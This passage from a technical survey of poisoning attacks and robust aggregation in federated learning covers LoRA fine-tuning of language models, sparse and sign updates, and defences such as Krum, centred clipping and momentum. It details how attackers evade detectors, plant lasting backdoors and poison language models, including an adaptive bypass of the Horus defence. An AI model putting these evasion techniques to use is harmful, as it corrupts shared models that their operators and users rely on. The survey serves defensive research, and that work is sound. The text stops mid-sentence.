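### What the factors hide

In the simplest case, a layer has one input and one output and the rank is 1, so the factors A and B are single numbers. One client sends A = 2 and B = 0.5, and another sends A = 0.5 and B = 2. Both products are 1, so the two clients are sending the same update. But the pairs of factors are 2.12 apart, and a distance-based rule that compares them would treat the updates as different. Averaging the factors also distorts the update, because both averages are 1.25 and their product is 1.56 instead of 1. If the pairs were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both products would again be 1, but the average factors would be zero and the updates would cancel out.

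Larger matrices can be factored in even more ways. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors AR and R⁻¹B have the same product as A and B. Honest clients probably use little of this freedom, since they all start the round from the same factors and train for a limited time, but a malicious client can choose any factoring. Suppose nine honest clients send (1, 1) and a malicious one sends (10, 0.1). The malicious client's product is also 1, so a server that tested only the products would accept it. But the average factors are 1.9 and 0.91, which multiply to 1.73 instead of 1. Testing the products therefore helps only if the server also averages the products.

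Distance between factors is also a poor measure of how much their product changes. With A = 10 and B = 0.1, the product is 1. Raising B by 0.1 doubles the product to 2, while raising A by 0.1 gives only 1.01. Since B starts at zero, it is likely to be the smaller factor early in training, when a shift in B has the largest relative effect on the product.

A server can allow for this by measuring each factor against its own honest spread, but it still misses how the two shifts combine. Suppose honest values of both A and B scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a client sends (1.1, 0.9), the product is 0.99, and if it sends (1.1, 1.1), the product is 1.21. Each factor in both pairs is one standard deviation from its mean. Honest deviations in A and B sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel, but an attacker can make them reinforce every time.

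Separate averaging also mixes the clients' factors. For ten clients, the product of the average A and the average B is the average of 100 products, and only ten of these combine an A and a B from the same client. If two of the ten clients are malicious, 64 of the products are entirely honest, 32 combine an honest factor with a malicious one, and four are entirely malicious. The malicious clients therefore affect 36 percent of the products being averaged, compared with 20 percent if the server averaged each client's own product. But because only four are entirely malicious, an attacker who wants a particular harmful product has to move the shared factors towards it over many rounds.

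### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, designed an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning for this setting. The attacker first tunes its own copy of the model until the copy gives the wrong answers the attacker wants. This produces a target pair of factors for each layer. During shared training, the malicious clients send factors that pull the shared ones towards this target. They keep each factor within the range of honest variation, which they estimate from what the server broadcasts. Apart from using the same target, they do not coordinate.

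The experiments used ten clients, two of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. They trained five language models, with between 124 million and 33 billion parameters, on a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers. The table gives three of the measures. BLEU scores how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer, with a maximum of 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower values mean more fluent text. The third is the share of answers with explicitly malicious content. Each cell gives the value without the attack, then with it.

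| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Malicious answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 / 0.71 | 14.9 / 30.4 | 1.4 / 6.6 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.77 / 0.83 | 21.6 / 33.7 | 0.4 / 3.7 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 0.81 / 0.81 | 18.0 / 38.0 | 3.1 / 5.1 |
| ChatGLM, 6 billion | 0.76 / 0.57 | 21.3 / 70.1 | 0.3 / 5.6 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.69 / 0.66 | 5.9 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.7 |

According to the paper's text, the attack lowered the BLEU score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.83 to 0.71, but in the paper's table the score rises from 0.77 to 0.83. The text's figures probably come from a mix-up of two columns, because 0.83 and 0.71 are the scores of the 13-billion and 7-billion models under attack. The abstract's loss of "up to 14.5%" seems to come from the same wrong pair. The largest loss in the table is 25 percent, for ChatGLM.

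The abstract also reports that errors increased by more than 800 percent. This matches a rise from 0.81 to 7.56 percent of answers on geography and engineering in the 7-billion-parameter model, a real effect but a much smaller one than it sounds. The claim that the attack preserves fluency is also doubtful, because perplexity rose by more than half in four of the five models and more than tripled in ChatGLM. An operator who tracked perplexity might well have become suspicious.

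None of three detectors caught the malicious clients reliably:

- A limit on how far a factor may deviate found none of them. The attack stays within the honest range by design, so this is no surprise.
- FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, found 1.2 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of the honest clients.
- Spectral signatures, a test for unusual directions in the data, found none and wrongly flagged 13.65 percent of the honest clients.

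Dong and colleagues say FoolsGold failed because the malicious updates pointed in the same direction as honest ones. If so, the honest clients must also have resembled one another, and similarity would no longer be a sign of an attack.

These results do not show that the gap between the factors and their product made the attack work. The server used plain averaging, which would also have let through a small, steady shift in full updates. Dong and colleagues did not run any of the detectors on the products or try a robust rule such as Krum, so the experiments leave open whether either would have helped. The weakness comes from a design choice, and a server that stacks the factors does not have it, although they call it "irreducible".

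### What a check on the product would cost

The obvious remedy is to test the products of the factors. Dong and colleagues suggest this, but warn that it would lose some of LoRA's efficiency. Elsewhere, they concede that low-rank algebra makes it feasible to reason about the product.

For any test based on distances or angles, the cost is in fact small. The server needs the inner product of two clients' updates, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For clients i and j it equals

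⟨AᵢBᵢ, AⱼBⱼ⟩ = trace[(AᵢᵀAⱼ)(BⱼBᵢᵀ)],

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Both matrices in round brackets are only r × r, so the server never has to compute a full product AB. Distances follow directly, because

‖AᵢBᵢ − AⱼBⱼ‖² = ⟨AᵢBᵢ, AᵢBᵢ⟩ + ⟨AⱼBⱼ, AⱼBⱼ⟩ − 2⟨AᵢBᵢ, AⱼBⱼ⟩.

The result does not depend on how a client factors its update. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are now at distance zero, as they should be.

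For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, one inner product takes about 2.1 million multiplications, 16 times as many as comparing the factors directly but an eighth as many as comparing two full matrices. Ten clients need 55 inner products, one for each pair and one for each client with itself, or about 115 million multiplications. This is negligible compared with the training itself, since passing just seven tokens (words or pieces of words) through the same matrix takes about as many.

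The server can use these inner products to run Krum, limit the length of updates, or compare their angles. If clients send complete factors, as in FedIT, each client's update is the product of its factors minus the product of the factors the server sent out. Subtracting the server's product doesn't change the distances between clients, and the server needs only a few more inner products, with its own factors, to compute lengths and angles.

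The warning about computation is more justified for rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median and the trimmed mean. These rules sort the clients' values at every entry of the product, so the server has to compute all 16.8 million entries for each client. The result would also usually not have a low rank, so the server could not send it back as two thin factors.

A correct check on the product that took little compute would still accept small shifts, for the same reason that Krum accepts them in full updates. In the example where A and B both scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, honest products have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The malicious product of 1.21 is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so many honest clients' products would be almost as far from it.

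Low rank does not rule out such shifts either. A matrix whose entries are all equal has rank 1, so an attacker could use one of the update's r dimensions to shift every weight of a layer by the same amount and use the others for honest training.

### A graph-based attack on the products

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, attack the products themselves. In their formulation, the server joins each client's products into one vector and compares these vectors, so the attack does not rely on the gap between factors and products.

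The attacker wants an update that is close to the honest ones and has similar correlations between its parameters. It represents the parameters as points in a graph and links them according to how similarly they vary across honest updates. It trains a neural network on this graph and uses the network to generate a new update with similar correlations. Finally, it adjusts this update to increase the global model's error while keeping the update within limits on distance and similarity.

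To do this, the attacker needs to see the updates of at least some honest clients before sending its own, and to know the server's thresholds. A malicious client in an ordinary system would know neither.

In the main experiments, five honest clients and two malicious ones trained small language models to classify texts by topic. The models were DistilBERT (about 67 million parameters), Pythia (160 million) and Qwen2.5 (500 million). On AG News, a set of news articles, the attack reduced accuracy by about 10 percent for DistilBERT, 26 percent for Pythia and 5.8 percent for Qwen2.5. The next table shows accuracy in percent on questions from Yahoo! Answers for different LoRA ranks.

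| Model | No attack, rank 8 | Attack, rank 8 | Attack, rank 32 | Attack, rank 128 | Attack, full updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.9 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 52.6 |
| Pythia | 64.0 | 49.1 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.3 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 59.4 | – |

If a low rank protects the model by limiting the updates an attacker can send, accuracy under attack should fall as the rank rises. It fell for DistilBERT, but Qwen2.5 did better at higher ranks and Pythia showed no clear trend. The comparison is incomplete because a higher rank may improve accuracy even without an attack, and the paper reports accuracy without an attack only for rank 8.

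Cai and colleagues conclude that their attack evades defences based on distance and similarity, because the malicious updates' distances and cosine similarities overlap with those of honest updates throughout training. This is plausible, but the server combined the updates with a weighted average, and they did not test the attack against Krum or any other robust rule.

They also compared their attack with the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues, which did little harm to the larger models. The shifted updates were easy to recognise because they were unusually close to the global update and to each other. A server that also rejected updates for being too central would catch them, whereas Krum selects central updates. The attack's weak effect may be due to the number of clients, because with five honest and two malicious clients, the corrected formula of Baruch and colleagues allows a shift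 of only about 0.25σ.

### Filtering on one part of the update

Other researchers argue that the structure of an update helps the defender, because some parts vary less than others among honest clients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, found that factor A varied much less than factor B, both from round to round and between clients. They measured this with singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. In A, the five largest singular values consistently made up more than 90 percent of the total, and their share was lower for poisoned clients than for an honest one. In B, the share fluctuated so much that it often did not distinguish the poisoned clients from the honest one.

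The Horus defence scores each client using only the singular values of its factor A. A client gets a high score if those values are more concentrated or more evenly spread than is usual in that round. The server removes the clients with the highest scores, then averages A and B separately, giving more weight to clients whose main direction matches that of the previous round.

Horus was built for image classifiers. Its tests used ten clients, two of them malicious in each round, with two kinds of neural network and heterogeneous data. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of the 54 combinations of three datasets, six attacks and three degrees of heterogeneity, including against Min-Max and the attacks of Fang et al. and Baruch et al. Its average lead over the next best defence was 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

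Low rank may not be the main reason for this success. Horus shares only the first and last layers of each model. In a test on CIFAR-10 without LoRA, sharing full updates of just these two layers gave 12.9 points more accuracy than sharing all layers.

An adaptive attacker could also get around Horus easily by training honestly, leaving A as it is and multiplying B by −1,000. The score would not change, because it does not depend on B. The weight would not change either, because it depends only on the line along which B mainly acts, not on B's sign or length. The server would then average in a factor that is 1,000 times too long and points the wrong way, much like the −54 that defeats the plain average. Even a perfectly accurate score would not be enough with the paper's example cutoff, the 95th percentile. Among ten clients, only one can exceed it, so at least one of the two malicious clients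 would stay in.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) also examines only part of each update, in this case the normalisation layers rather than a low-rank factor. These layers rescale the values passing through a language model and contain only a small fraction of its parameters. The server compares each client's changes to these layers with the median of the latest changes from all the clients it has seen. If the clients in a round fall into two groups, the server keeps the group closer to the median. It then averages the full updates of the remaining clients.

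Li and colleagues trained three types of language model from scratch with 200 clients. When 40 percent of the clients trained on false target words, FedLNS achieved a lower perplexity than all six defences they compared it with, by up to 18.6 percent. These malicious clients followed the training procedure honestly on bad data, so they did not control how their normalisation layers changed. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers that imitate honest changes to these layers. An attacker that writes its own updates could copy the normalisation layers from an honest training run and make its harmful changes to other parameters. FedLNS also cannot be applied directly to LoRA, because clients that send only A and B leave the normalisation layers unchanged.

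### Sharing only what clients have in common

CLAIR, proposed by He and colleagues, avoids the factoring problem by working with whole weight matrices. It assumes that honest clients have different B matrices but nearly the same A, apart from the choice of factoring. This means that their adapters respond to the same r combinations of inputs but use them differently. If client i has the weights W + ABᵢ and client j has W + ABⱼ, the difference is A(Bᵢ − Bⱼ). The original weights W cancel, so the server does not need them, and the difference should involve only the r shared combinations.

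The server computes this difference for every pair of clients. It then splits the differences into a low-rank part, which holds the structure that the honest clients share, and a part that is zero for most pairs. The server excludes clients that keep appearing in the second part, because they violate the shared structure. He and colleagues prove that this recovers the shared structure exactly without noise, and approximately if the noise is small. The method can identify the bad clients reliably only if they also differ clearly enough from the honest ones.

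A malicious client could pass this test by keeping the honest A and sending a harmful B. But it would gain little, because CLAIR does not average the clients' B matrices into one model. Each client keeps its own weights for the shared combinations of inputs, and averaging affects only what lies outside them, where the honest clients should agree. The attacker can then make only shifts outside the shared structure that are too small for the server to detect. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical, with one experiment in which small language models learned to copy text. CLAIR also aims to improve each client's own model rather than train one model for everyone.

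In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) prove what such a division can achieve. Their clients share all of the model except the last layer, the head, which each client fits to its own data and never sends. The server uses a robust rule to combine the updates to the shared part.

When each client has its own head, the lasting error that Karimireddy and colleagues traced to disagreement between honest clients can disappear. Toso and colleagues assume that, with separate heads, some version of the shared part would suit every honest client. The honest updates then agree more as training approaches that version. In their bound, every remaining term shrinks with more rounds or more examples per client.

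If this assumption fails, for example because a children's hospital and a cancer clinic need different features from the same scan, no choice of heads will make their updates agree, and the old error returns. The proof also requires each client to fit its head exactly in every round and the aggregation rule to have a sufficiently small robustness coefficient. When these conditions hold, the method weakens small-shift attacks by reducing the spread of honest updates that they exploit.

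### Restricting what an update can express

A system can limit the changes any update can make instead of looking for bad updates. *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express* (2026) takes 196 public LoRA adapters for the language model flan-t5-large and estimates a low-dimensional space that contains the changes they have in common. Training can then change the model only within this space. The restricted training performed as well as ordinary LoRA on clean data, and it blocked the poisoned objectives in the tests. However, the model cannot learn a useful change that no adapter in the pool contains.

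The work is not about federated learning, but a server could use the same idea by projecting each client's product onto the trusted space before averaging. The server would define that space using adapters from outside the round, so it would not need an honest majority of clients to do so. Those adapters would have to be free of tampering, which public collections do not guarantee.

The restriction also does not prevent harmful changes inside the space. An attacker could push the model towards a legitimate adapter for the wrong task, or reverse a direction that honest clients need. Removing a backdoor by projection may not be permanent either. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies this defence for LoRA and distinguishes suppressing a backdoor from erasing it, since a suppressed backdoor can become active again.

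## Sparse, sign and ranked updates

Clients can also save upload time without low-rank factors by reporting only some of the parameters, sending only the sign of each one as a single bit, or ranking the network's connections by importance. Signs and ranks carry no magnitude, so no client can send an oversized value. But the outcome then depends heavily on which clients are in the majority, and with sparse updates, each parameter has its own majority.

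### Who chooses the parameters

In a sparse update, a client reports values for only some of the parameters. Konečný and colleagues drew a new random list of parameters, called a random mask, for each client in each round, and the client then trained only the parameters on its list. In tests on CIFAR-10, random masks worked much better than low-rank updates of the same size and hardly increased the number of rounds.

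Alternatively, a client can train the whole model and report the parameters that changed most. The server then receives the largest changes, but each client decides which parameters it influences.

Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and each client reports 10 percent of the parameters. If the 40 honest clients spread their choices evenly, about four of them report any given parameter. If all 10 malicious clients also report that parameter, they supply 10 of its roughly 14 values and control the median, although 80 percent of the clients are honest. The table gives the share of parameters on which malicious values outnumber honest ones, assuming honest clients choose at random.

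| Who chooses the parameters | Parameters with a malicious majority (%) |
|---|---|
| Clients, and all ten malicious ones pick the same parameters | 9.9 |
| Clients, and the malicious ones split into two groups of five | 12.6 |
| Server, with a separate random mask for each client | 4.0 |
| Server, with one mask for all clients | 0 |

Honest clients probably overlap more than this in the parameters they choose, since they train the same model. Popular parameters would then have a larger honest majority, but others would have hardly any honest reports, and a single malicious client can set any parameter that no honest client reports.

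If the server counted missing values as zeros, every parameter would have 50 values again. But about 36 of them would be zeros filled in for honest clients, so the median would nearly always be zero and the model would not learn.

If the server assigns each client's mask, malicious clients cannot choose to target the same parameters, because the server can ignore any value outside a client's mask. When each client has a separate mask, malicious clients still form a majority by chance on 4 percent of the parameters, or 40,000 in a model with a million. These parameters change every round, and the attacker cannot choose them. Giving all clients the same mask prevents these chance majorities, as long as most of the clients drawn for the round are honest.

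Who draws the mask also matters. In the scheme of Konečný and colleagues, the client sends its values with a random seed, a number the server can use to reconstruct the mask. A client that picks its own seed can try different ones until the mask includes a parameter it wants. If each mask covers 10 percent of the parameters, the client needs about ten tries to include one chosen parameter, but about a million to include six. The server can prevent this by issuing the seeds.

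### Sparsity as a defence

In *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), the server chooses which parameters to change once clients have sent their complete updates. It limits the length of each update by norm-bounding, averages the updates, adds what it left out in earlier rounds, and changes only the k parameters with the largest totals. An attacker usually wants to change different parameters from the honest clients, and needs large values to get them into the top k. The length limit restricts those values.

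In the main tests, 2 percent of the clients were malicious and the server drew 100 clients per round. Each client had images of only one class, and the attacker wanted the model to mislabel 500 chosen images. On FEMNIST, 1,000 of 35,000 clients were malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read every 7 as a 1. All four defences limited the length of updates. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent, with a dash where the model failed to learn.

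| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | – |
| Bulyan | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | – |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

These results are impressive, but SparseFed reduces accuracy more than the paper suggests. The paper reports a loss of at most one percentage point. In its own comparison without an attack, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.0 to 79.8 percent with k = 1,000, the setting it describes for the main tests. With k = 50,000, accuracy was 87.0 percent. An appendix also reports a success rate of 25.6 percent, rather than 4.6 percent, for the attack on CIFAR-10, again with 2 percent malicious clients.

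Sparsity did not work as a defence without the length limit. When Panda and colleagues removed the limit, 1 percent of the clients could flip the labels of all the chosen images, because they could make their values large enough to fill the list.

They also tested an adaptive attacker that knows in advance which k parameters the server will change and confines its whole update to them. It did hardly any better than the ordinary attack. This attacker doesn't try to influence which parameters the server chooses, but another might. An update of length 5, spread evenly over the model's 6.6 million parameters, changes each by about 0.002. Concentrated on 100 parameters, an update of the same length changes each by 0.5, which might be enough to get them chosen.

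The paper also proves a limit on how far poisoning can move the final model:

Λ(1 + 2kc)^Λ × (ρ + 2γ).

Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, c measures how strongly a change in the model affects each entry of the gradient, ρ is the amount of poison per round, and γ is the amount the server leaves out. Without sparsity, the total number of parameters d replaces 2k, so sparsity makes the limit much smaller, but it is still far too large to guarantee anything in practice. With k = 1,000, Λ ≈ 240 (from the learning rates used on CIFAR-10) and c = 1/4 (the value Panda and colleagues derive for a one-layer network), the limit has more than 600 digits.

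### Sparsity as an opening for attackers

A backdoor often fades after the attacker leaves, because honest training overwrites it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) makes the backdoor last longer by placing it in parameters that change little during training. Across ten language and image tasks, this roughly doubled how long backdoors survived.

Letting clients choose which parameters to report could make such an attack easier. If honest clients report only their largest changes, they rarely report the parameters where the backdoor is, so few honest values would counter the attacker's when it plants the backdoor or overwrite it later. SparseFed would hold back small changes to these parameters at first, but the server adds them up over the rounds, so they could eventually become large enough for it to apply.

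Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, instead vary the attacker's shift across parameters. All clients send complete updates. The malicious ones shift most parameters by the small amount Baruch and colleagues use, about 0.25σ with 5 malicious clients out of 25, but shift a selected 0.5 percent by 1.5σ. These are the weights that a pruning algorithm, normally used to find weights a network can do without, would keep.

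If σ is the same for every parameter, the larger shifts increase the update's distance from the honest mean only from 0.25σ√d to 0.27σ√d. Shifting every parameter by 1.5σ would increase it to 1.5σ√d. That is too far for Krum, whose limit is about 1.25σ√d for these numbers of clients, according to the simplified calculation from the earlier sections. This is consistent with the experiments, in which Multi-Krum accepted all the malicious updates at a uniform shift of 1σ and none at 1.5σ.

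The next table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Clients had similar data except in the last column.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Baruch et al. | Min-Sum | Pruning-assisted attack | Same attack, heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Bulyan | 87.6 | 47.1 | 41.1 | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 10.0 |
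| Median | 88.0 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Geometric median | 88.2 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 10.0 |
| Centred clipping | 87.4 | 80.7 | 55.5 | 33.9 | 17.6 |

The 39.5 for the trimmed mean is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 63.4 for what appears to be the same test. The other results show a clear advantage over the older attacks. The choice of parameters mattered most against Multi-Krum. Accuracy stayed at 81.3 percent when the attacker picked its 0.5 percent of parameters at random, but was 15.5 percent under a version that used pruning to choose parameters. The malicious clients knew the honest updates in these tests, but Özfatura and colleagues found that the attacks were equally strong when the clients estimated those updates from their own data.

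### Voting on signs

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, reduce each value in an update to its sign. Each client sends one bit per parameter, indicating whether the parameter should rise or fall. The server sends back the majority's choice, and the parameter moves by a fixed step in that direction. This uses a thirty-second of the usual communication, and a malicious client has only one vote per parameter, like any other client.

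Suppose 5 of 25 clients are malicious and a parameter should rise. If 17 of the 20 honest clients vote for a rise and three vote against, the malicious clients lose 17 to 8. But if the honest vote is 12 to 8, the five malicious votes make it 12 to 13 and the parameter falls. The attacker wins whenever the honest margin is below five. A narrow win moves the parameter as far as a unanimous vote, so the attacker gains most where honest clients are nearly evenly divided.

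With an odd number of clients, the winning sign is the sign of the median. In the earlier calculation for the attack of Fang and colleagues, 20 percent malicious clients shifted the median by about 0.3σ, so they would win most votes on parameters whose average change is smaller than 0.3σ. Such parameters probably become common as training continues. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, every entry of the gradient fell below 1.15σ within about 40 passes through the data, though this does not show how many were below 0.3σ.

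Bernstein and colleagues prove that training converges as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but only if the attackers are "blind", meaning that each may reverse or randomise the signs of its own gradient but must decide how before seeing it. This restriction makes a large difference in close votes. Suppose each of 20 honest clients has a 60 percent chance of voting for the right direction, which gives that direction an average margin of four votes. Five blind attackers that reverse their votes are wrong only 60 percent of the time, so they cut the average margin to three. If the five instead know the right direction and always vote against it, the wrong direction wins by one vote on average.

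The proof also needs large batches and noise that is symmetric around a single peak. Bernstein and colleagues show why symmetry matters with a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is 4.1, but its sign is negative 90 percent of the time. Heterogeneous data can cause the same mismatch, as they did with the median.

In Bernstein and colleagues' largest experiment, seven machines trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The model still learned when three of the machines (43 percent) reversed the signs they sent, although training was slightly unstable until the researchers reduced the step size. On CIFAR-10, also with seven machines, Multi-Krum collapsed once more than two were malicious, while sign voting deteriorated gradually. The attackers in both experiments were blind, and Bernstein and colleagues present the method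 mainly as protection against faults such as network errors.

Özfatura and colleagues tested sign voting against stronger attacks, with 5 of 25 clients malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, their pruning-assisted attack reduced accuracy by 35 percent when clients had similar data and by 55 percent when they did not. Sign voting still did better than the other rules in that test, under which training failed completely.

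### Ranking the connections

*FRL* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021), later retitled *Every Vote Counts*, introduced federated rank learning. The server creates a network with random weights, which the clients do not change. Each client ranks the network's connections by their importance for its own data. The server combines the rankings and keeps the top connections as the final network. Because a client can only submit an ordering, it cannot make a value larger than the rules allow.

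The server adds up ranks, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, although Mozaffari and colleagues describe this as a vote. The difference matters when two connections have similar totals. Suppose the network has four connections, A to D, and the server keeps two. Each client gives from 4 points for the most important connection to 1 for the least. Three honest clients rank them A, B, C, D, and a fourth ranks them A, C, B, D. The fifth client is malicious.

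| Ranking from the malicious client | A | B | C | D | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 11 | 9 | 4 | A and B |
| D, C, B, A | 17 | 13 | 12 | 8 | A and B |
| C, A, D, B | 19 | 12 | 13 | 6 | A and C |

The attacker achieves nothing by reversing the whole ranking, because it wastes most of its points on A and D, whose places are safe. It can replace B with C just by moving C to the top and B to the bottom. B would have won a simple vote against C by three to two.

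In a layer with N connections, one client can change a connection's total by at most N − 1 points, so f malicious clients can change it by at most f(N − 1). Gong and colleagues prove that only connections within that distance of the cutoff are vulnerable. With one malicious client out of 25, 11 percent of connections were vulnerable on MNIST and 10 percent on CIFAR-10. With 40 percent malicious clients, all of them were. However, an attacker cannot move all vulnerable connections at once, because raising one in the ranking lowers others.

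The attack estimates the honest totals from the malicious clients' own data or from the previous global ranking. It then reorders only the vulnerable connections to change their totals as much as possible. In the main experiments, 20 percent of 1,000 clients were malicious, the server drew 25 clients per round, and all clients had similar data. The attack removed 53 percent of the model's accuracy on average, so a model with 90 percent accuracy would fall to about 42 percent. This loss was 3.7 times as large as that from earlier attacks.

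This average includes tests in which the server also applied robust rules such as Krum to the rankings. Gong and colleagues then designed a defence against their own attack, but the attack still worked.

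## Defences that rest on other assumptions

Krum, the median and similar rules compare the updates of a single round and rely on what most clients agree on. A server can also check each client's past updates, examine how all the parameters vary together, or test the updates on its own data. Some designs keep several models at once, or prove cryptographically that the server applied its rule correctly.

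### Memory of past rounds

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no aggregation rule that ignores earlier rounds can fully protect against small shifts that point the same way in every round.

Suppose all clients are honest and each sends 1 for some parameter with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The correct average is 0.1. Now suppose honest clients always send 0, but slightly more than a tenth of the clients are malicious and send just enough 1s to imitate the same random pattern. The correct average is now 0. In both cases about 10 percent of the values the server receives each round are 1s, so a rule that uses only the current values must give the same answer. Over many rounds the cases look quite different, because the 1s come from changing clients in the first case and always from the same group in the second.

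The theorem covers every rule whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round. These include Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. For some strongly convex losses, the error that remains after any number of rounds is at least of the order of (f/n)·dσ² divided by the curvature of the loss, even when all clients have similar data. The proof needs at least 4(1 + log t) malicious clients for t rounds, or about 23 for 100 rounds, so it does not cover a consortium of ten hospitals.

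Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is momentum, which means that each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁.

Here gₜ is the client's gradient in round t, and β is typically 0.9 or 0.99. If the true gradient changes slowly, averaging reduces the spread among honest clients from σ to σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is about 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. A malicious shift of 1σ, which would look ordinary without averaging, is now more than four standard deviations from the mean for β = 0.9 and more than fourteen for β = 0.99. The attacker can switch to a smaller shift, but that does less harm. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with momentum converges under any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness.

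They also introduced centred clipping, which did well against the mimic attack. The server uses its previous aggregate v as the starting guess and τ as the maximum length of a deviation:

new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

If v is 1.0, τ is 0.5 and the five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −54, the last client's deviation from v shrinks from −55 to −0.5 and the result is 0.9. In general, f malicious clients can contribute at most fτ/n to the change in v. Karimireddy and colleagues also criticise the median because it can be wrong even when there is no attacker and all clients have similar data. For example, if honest values follow the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26, however many clients there are.

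These guarantees assume that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the attacker could use different clients in each round, the lower bound would apply to every algorithm, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server register all participants in advance. This suits a consortium, but in a network of a billion phones, each phone takes part so rarely that it has hardly any history to average.

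### Attackers that use the past as well

Any client can calculate the server's previous aggregate from the last two versions of the shared model and the size of the training step. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that relies on this.

Earlier attacks add their shift to the current honest mean, so relative to v, their update consists of an honest change plus the shift. Clipping shortens both, and part of what remains still helps the training. The new attack adds its shift directly to v, so it can use the full length τ that clipping allows to do harm. Because clipping depends only on the length of a deviation, the malicious clients can also choose its direction. They shift at right angles to the recent direction of training, which is less conspicuous than pushing backwards.

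Momentum even helps the attacker here. It keeps the direction of training stable from round to round, so a shift at right angles to that direction also stays stable and accumulates. Özfatura and colleagues confirmed the importance of this accumulation using the older attack of Baruch and colleagues. The attack's shifts in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 with β = 0.9. When the researchers reversed the sign of the shift in every other round, the model trained normally.

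The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with 5 of 25 clients malicious and similar data on all clients. Centred clipping used τ = 1.

| Rule | β | Baruch et al. | Xie et al. | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 22.8 |
| Centred clipping | 0.9 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 46.2 |
| Centred clipping | 0.99 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 49.6 | 85.0 | 60.7 |
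| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 71.8 | 85.4 | 61.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.99 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 65.9 |

Momentum works against the older attacks. Under the new one, accuracy with centred clipping stayed nearly 40 points below the roughly 87 percent that the model reached under ineffective attacks. The trimmed mean, which has no reference point to exploit, did better. Özfatura and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the honest updates, but the attack relies mainly on the previous aggregate, so an attacker who knows less could probably run a similar one.

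On heterogeneous data, the older attack by Baruch and colleagues became effective again and held centred clipping to about 61 percent, even with momentum. This is expected because momentum averages out random noise but not lasting differences between clients. The choice of τ also mattered more than Karimireddy and colleagues had suggested. On heterogeneous MNIST data with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the model failed to learn even without an attacker.

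Özfatura and colleagues then repaired the defence by making the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts clients by how similar their updates are to the previous aggregate and forms small groups that mix similar and dissimilar clients. It then clips each group's average in turn, updating the reference point after each one. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to the level without an attack. But the tests reused attacks designed for other rules, so they do not show how well the repaired defence would resist an attacker that knows about it.

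### Directions with too much variance

Spectral methods look for coordination within a single round. If an attack shifts every parameter by σ, no single parameter looks abnormal, and the malicious updates are an ordinary distance from the rest. But they all lie on the same side of the honest mean, which stretches the set of updates in one direction.

Suppose that a share f/n of the clients adds the same shift of length L. If honest updates have variance σ² in every direction, the variance along the shift is about

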